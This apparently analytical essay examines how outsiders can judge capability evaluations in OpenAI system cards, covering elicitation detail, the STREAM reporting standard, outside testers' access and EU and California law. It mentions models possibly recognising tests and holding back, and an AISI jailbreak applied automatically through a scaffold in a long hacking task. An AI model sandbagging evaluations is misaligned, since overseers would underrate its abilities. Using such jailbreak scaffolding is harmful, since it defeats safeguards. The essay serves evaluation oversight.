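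Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI credit for admitting that the new Astra was High in self-improvement "rather than dodging". Better elicitation couldn't undo that rating, but it could still change the ruling on GPT-6.2 Sol and the ruling that neither model is Critical in biology. The new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the High-level biology tests and slightly better on the Critical-level ones. Mowshowitz thought they probably didn't deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he wasn't confident. He worried that they might recognize the tests and hold back, which had become harder to dismiss because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested.

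## What outsiders can check

OpenAI's staff can read the transcripts of a test and run it again if a score looks wrong. Outsiders usually have only the system card, and sometimes a report from an organization that had access to the model for a few days or weeks.

Suppose a card gives a score of 40% on a set of hacking puzzles, and 60% would be worrying. To judge whether a skilled attacker could close that gap, a reader needs to know:

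- which version OpenAI tested, and how the released version compared with it
- how often the model refused on that particular test
- whether OpenAI fine-tuned the model for the task, and what it scored in the same set-up beforehand
- what scaffold and tools the model had, and what happened when its context window filled up
- how many tokens and how much time each attempt allowed, and how many attempts ran out
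- how many attempts the model had, and whether 40% is its average or the share of puzzles it solved at least once
- what it scored with smaller budgets, which shows whether the score was still rising at the largest one

A score of 40% is poor evidence of the model's limit if half the failed attempts ran out of tokens. If hardly any did, and doubling the token budget added only one percentage point, the score was probably close to the best the model could do with those tools.

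### The STREAM comparison

STREAM is a 2025 standard for reporting tests in system cards, written with advice from governments, universities and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria for chemical and biological question sets. They cover the test's relevance to a real threat, its grading, the elicitation, the model's scores, the human scores used for comparison, and the conclusions. Some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those graded by people.

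In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the company had satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down why. All three discussed the disagreements and voted on a few. They also sent their judgments to the companies for comment. They left out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps real people, because STREAM doesn't yet cover those.

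For o3, OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can fix laboratory procedures. For the long written questions about creating a biological threat, it satisfied 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

None of the three companies fully described how it had elicited its model's abilities, gave an example question, or specified what result would show that its conclusions were wrong. Zach Stein-Perlman had complained about this last omission when he criticized OpenAI's ruling on o3.

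The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so they couldn't have followed it. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Critics are right that a reader can't judge o3's elicitation from its system card, but OpenAI reported about as much as Anthropic and considerably more than Google. A count of criteria is a crude measure when the question is whether a score is too low, because leaving out the scaffold matters much more than leaving out how well two graders agreed.

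Most of the gaps would be easy to fill. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, at least one company had at least partly met the standard, so each could improve by copying the others. For example, all three used some version of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals and no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

### Checking the Astra card

The card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is a useful one to check because it contains both a Critical ruling and rulings that Astra had not reached a level. Three months earlier, OpenAI had published a list of what outside testers should report. The table puts the two side by side:

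| What a reader needs | What OpenAI reported for Astra | What OpenAI asked outside testers to report |
|---|---|---|
| Version | For SecureBio's knowledge scores, a pre-release checkpoint that wasn't the helpful-only one | The model and its reasoning setting |
| Refusals | Two scores on each High-level biology test, one of them counting refusals as correct | How many answers refusals had compromised |
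| Fine-tuning | A general account of methods that covers only scaffolding and prompting | Nothing |
| Scaffold | For the attacks on a browser and an operating system, Codex with web access and up to 64 copies of the model | The scaffold and tools, and why they suit the claim |
| Budget | Hours taken for those attacks, and a limit on tokens for ExploitGym | Turns, tokens, time and cost |
| Attempts | Five on ExploitBench, and both one and four on SRE-Bench | Attempts and retries |
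| Whether scores were still rising | Success on ExploitGym at different numbers of tokens | A clear statement if they were, with the score described as a lower bound |

OpenAI's reporting is best in cybersecurity. ExploitGym has 869 known software flaws, each with a demonstration that triggers it, and the model has to turn the demonstration into an attack that runs code on another machine. OpenAI reported how the success rate changed with the number of tokens used, so a reader can see whether the rate was leveling off before the token limit. OpenAI kept the model offline, partly to stop it from cheating, but this may have lowered the scores below what an attacker with web access could get from the model.

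On SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a program behaves without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when it had four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better elicitation could raise Astra's score by at most 0.8 percentage points.

The number of attempts also affects how to read Astra's 100% on ExploitBench. The test has 16 milestones between reaching the faulty code and taking control of the program. OpenAI combined the milestones from five attempts and gave full marks if any attempt took control. This is a sensible way to measure what a persistent attacker could do, but it doesn't mean Astra succeeds every time. OpenAI also noted that it had changed the scoring since the GPT-5.6 card, which raised the results slightly, so part of the change between the two cards isn't progress.

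Readers need more than a score to interpret the results of a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired. Exactly one of the five candidate designs was correct, but the model didn't know that. Astra and its helpful-only variant both scored 0.0%, and Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one design at random would be right about 20% of the time, so a lack of biological knowledge can't easily explain a score of zero. Perhaps Astra kept naming several designs, or none, when the scoring required exactly one. It would be a mistake to treat the zero as evidence that Astra is safe.

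OpenAI gave the most detail for its Critical ruling in cybersecurity, which needed it least. For the ruling that Astra is below Critical in biology, readers have scores from a helpful-only variant but don't know how often that variant still refused.

In its guidance to outside testers, OpenAI describes elicitation methods as "harness choices used to draw out the result", which leaves out fine-tuning. That may be reasonable for testers who can't retrain the model. But if OpenAI applied the same guidance to its own system cards, it could satisfy every item without revealing whether it had fine-tuned the model, which was Steven Adler's original complaint.

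### What has to stay private

Some of the missing detail would be dangerous to publish. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive information about new biological threats from a version of the model without refusals. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes passages of the card saying that the work took place under tight security and that OpenAI didn't publish the specific findings. OpenAI did publish the experts' overall verdict that the model was weak at coming up with new threats.

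OpenAI told the experts to use "minimal and open-ended prompts", to imitate someone without specialist knowledge looking for ideas. This is a reasonable way to test what a novice might stumble on, but it is a poor test of the Critical threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a new threat, because an expert would ask much better questions. Readers can make this criticism only because OpenAI disclosed the instructions, which revealed nothing hazardous. Most of what readers need to know about elicitation, such as token limits and refusal rates, would also be no use to someone trying to make a weapon.

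STREAM also allows for secrecy. A company can leave out sensitive details and still get credit if an outside party confirms them.

OpenAI tried other new biology tests on GPT-6.2 Astra that outsiders will find hard to repeat. In one, the model predicted the results of 21 experiments that seven academics hadn't yet shared publicly. Because the results were unpublished, the model couldn't have seen the answers, but nobody else can run the test. In another, an outside organization, Sequitur Research, had the model carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human steering. OpenAI had not decided what score on that test would be concerning, so even with a complete account of the set-up, readers couldn't work out what the result means for a ruling.

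### What outside testers have received

An outside tester can check things that a reader can't, as long as it has enough time and the right versions of the model. These are some of the arrangements since 2025:

| Tester | Model | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-4.5 | 7 days | Earlier checkpoints |
| METR | o3 and o4-mini | 15 days for both | Earlier checkpoints |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | 3 days | The model's written reasoning |
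| SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days | Several variants, one of them without biological safeguards |

Government testers in the US and the UK have also had access to less restricted versions. For example, AISI tested both Astra models without their cyber safeguards.

Outside testers now have deeper access than before. OpenAI says METR and Apollo have been able to use its models' written reasoning in their tests since GPT-5, and that it provides these records where testers need them to look for deception, sandbagging or awareness of being tested. It also now gives testers specific advice on getting the best performance from its models. METR did not have such advice when it tested o1.

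The time testers get hasn't improved as clearly. Eighteen days is enough to run many question sets and look into odd results, but three days is very little time to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model. AISI also ran short of time with Astra. Even a better-equipped tester may produce only a loose lower bound on a model's abilities if the deadline is tight.

OpenAI also decides which organizations get access and on what terms. The most useful change it could make is to let trusted testers fine-tune a closed model under OpenAI's security. They could then measure how much fine-tuning raises a score, which outsiders can't work out just from a model's answers.

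### Where outsiders found more, and where they agreed

METR found that o1 performed much better on long tasks than OpenAI's own autonomy results suggested. In the virology test, the question format seems to have hidden progress from o1 to o3. Both models scored 59% when OpenAI asked them to pick one correct answer. SecureBio's recommended format, published after the o3 card, requires a model to identify every correct answer. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

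Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have stopped distinguishing between strong models. This is uncertain because 59% doesn't look like a ceiling and OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. Either way, a reader with only OpenAI's result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, at a time when OpenAI considered its models close to the High threshold.

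AISI found more than OpenAI in a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its experts discovered a jailbreak that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's Codex software to build a scaffold that applied the jailbreak automatically at each turn of a long task. A tester who had only typed requests into a chat window could have missed how serious the weakness was. OpenAI cited this as an example of why testers should match the effort of a real attacker.

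Average scores can also hide an important result. On SecureBio's test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.728, almost the same as Sol's 0.726. But Astra also produced the first response SecureBio had seen get full credit on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted how efficient and reliable the method would be in practice, but someone with bad intentions needs only one good answer.

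In other cases the outsiders got similar results. SecureBio scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 57.8% on its own virology test, excluding questions the model refused. That is between OpenAI's two scores for virology troubleshooting, which is about what one would expect if both had measured the same ability properly. SecureBio also found mixed changes in biology for Astra and no sudden jump, which fits OpenAI's results as Mowshowitz summarized them.

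The two sets of results could still be wrong in the same way, because a model that recognizes biology tests could hold back for both testers. Agreement is more convincing when the tests are very different. For example, EconoTimes reported that Sol failed every attempt on AISI's simulated company network, while both Astra models succeeded. OpenAI had already found the same division between Sol and Astra using attacks on real software.

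Outsiders have also found less than OpenAI did, as when Irregular tested Astra on hardened targets. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Sol solved 6 of 10, with an average of 27%. Sol looks a good deal less dangerous from its average alone than from what it could do with repeated attempts.

An outside result is best treated as another lower bound on the model's ability. If it differs from OpenAI's score, and neither involved cheating or leaked answers, the higher score is closer to what the model can do.

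### What the law requires

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, a day before its guidance to testers. The framework explains how OpenAI's practices fit the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

The code expands on the EU's AI Act, which requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". That phrase leaves plenty of room for argument about what counts as good elicitation, but the code is more specific. Signatories, including OpenAI, agree to use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging, and to match what people who might misuse the model could get out of it. The code's examples of such methods include better scaffolds, more computing power and fine-tuning.

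In this respect the code is closer to version 1 of the Preparedness Framework than to version 2, which gives fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when releasing a model's weights. But the code doesn't require a fine-tuned version for every test. OpenAI could argue that it can match misusers' abilities without fine-tuning, because they can't retrain a closed model. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

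California's act instead requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, without prescribing a testing method. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved. They may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about these risks or how they manage them. How much elicitation the act requires therefore depends largely on what each company has promised.

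Whether California can enforce one of OpenAI's promises may depend on which document contains it. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The Frontier Governance Framework applies the parts of the Preparedness Framework that are relevant to OpenAI's legal duties. If the commitment to test with almost no refusals and the best available scaffolds counts as one of those extra practices, California might find it hard to enforce. The rule against misleading statements could still apply if OpenAI described its tests as stronger than they were.

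The legal document is broader than OpenAI's policy in one way. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a danger category in version 2 of its policy.

California's attorney general enforces the state's act and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The European Commission enforces the AI Act and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026.

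The public may not learn much from the European rules, because companies send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and may publish only summaries. But the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It therefore wouldn't have to rely on the system card if it doubted that OpenAI had brought out everything a model could do.
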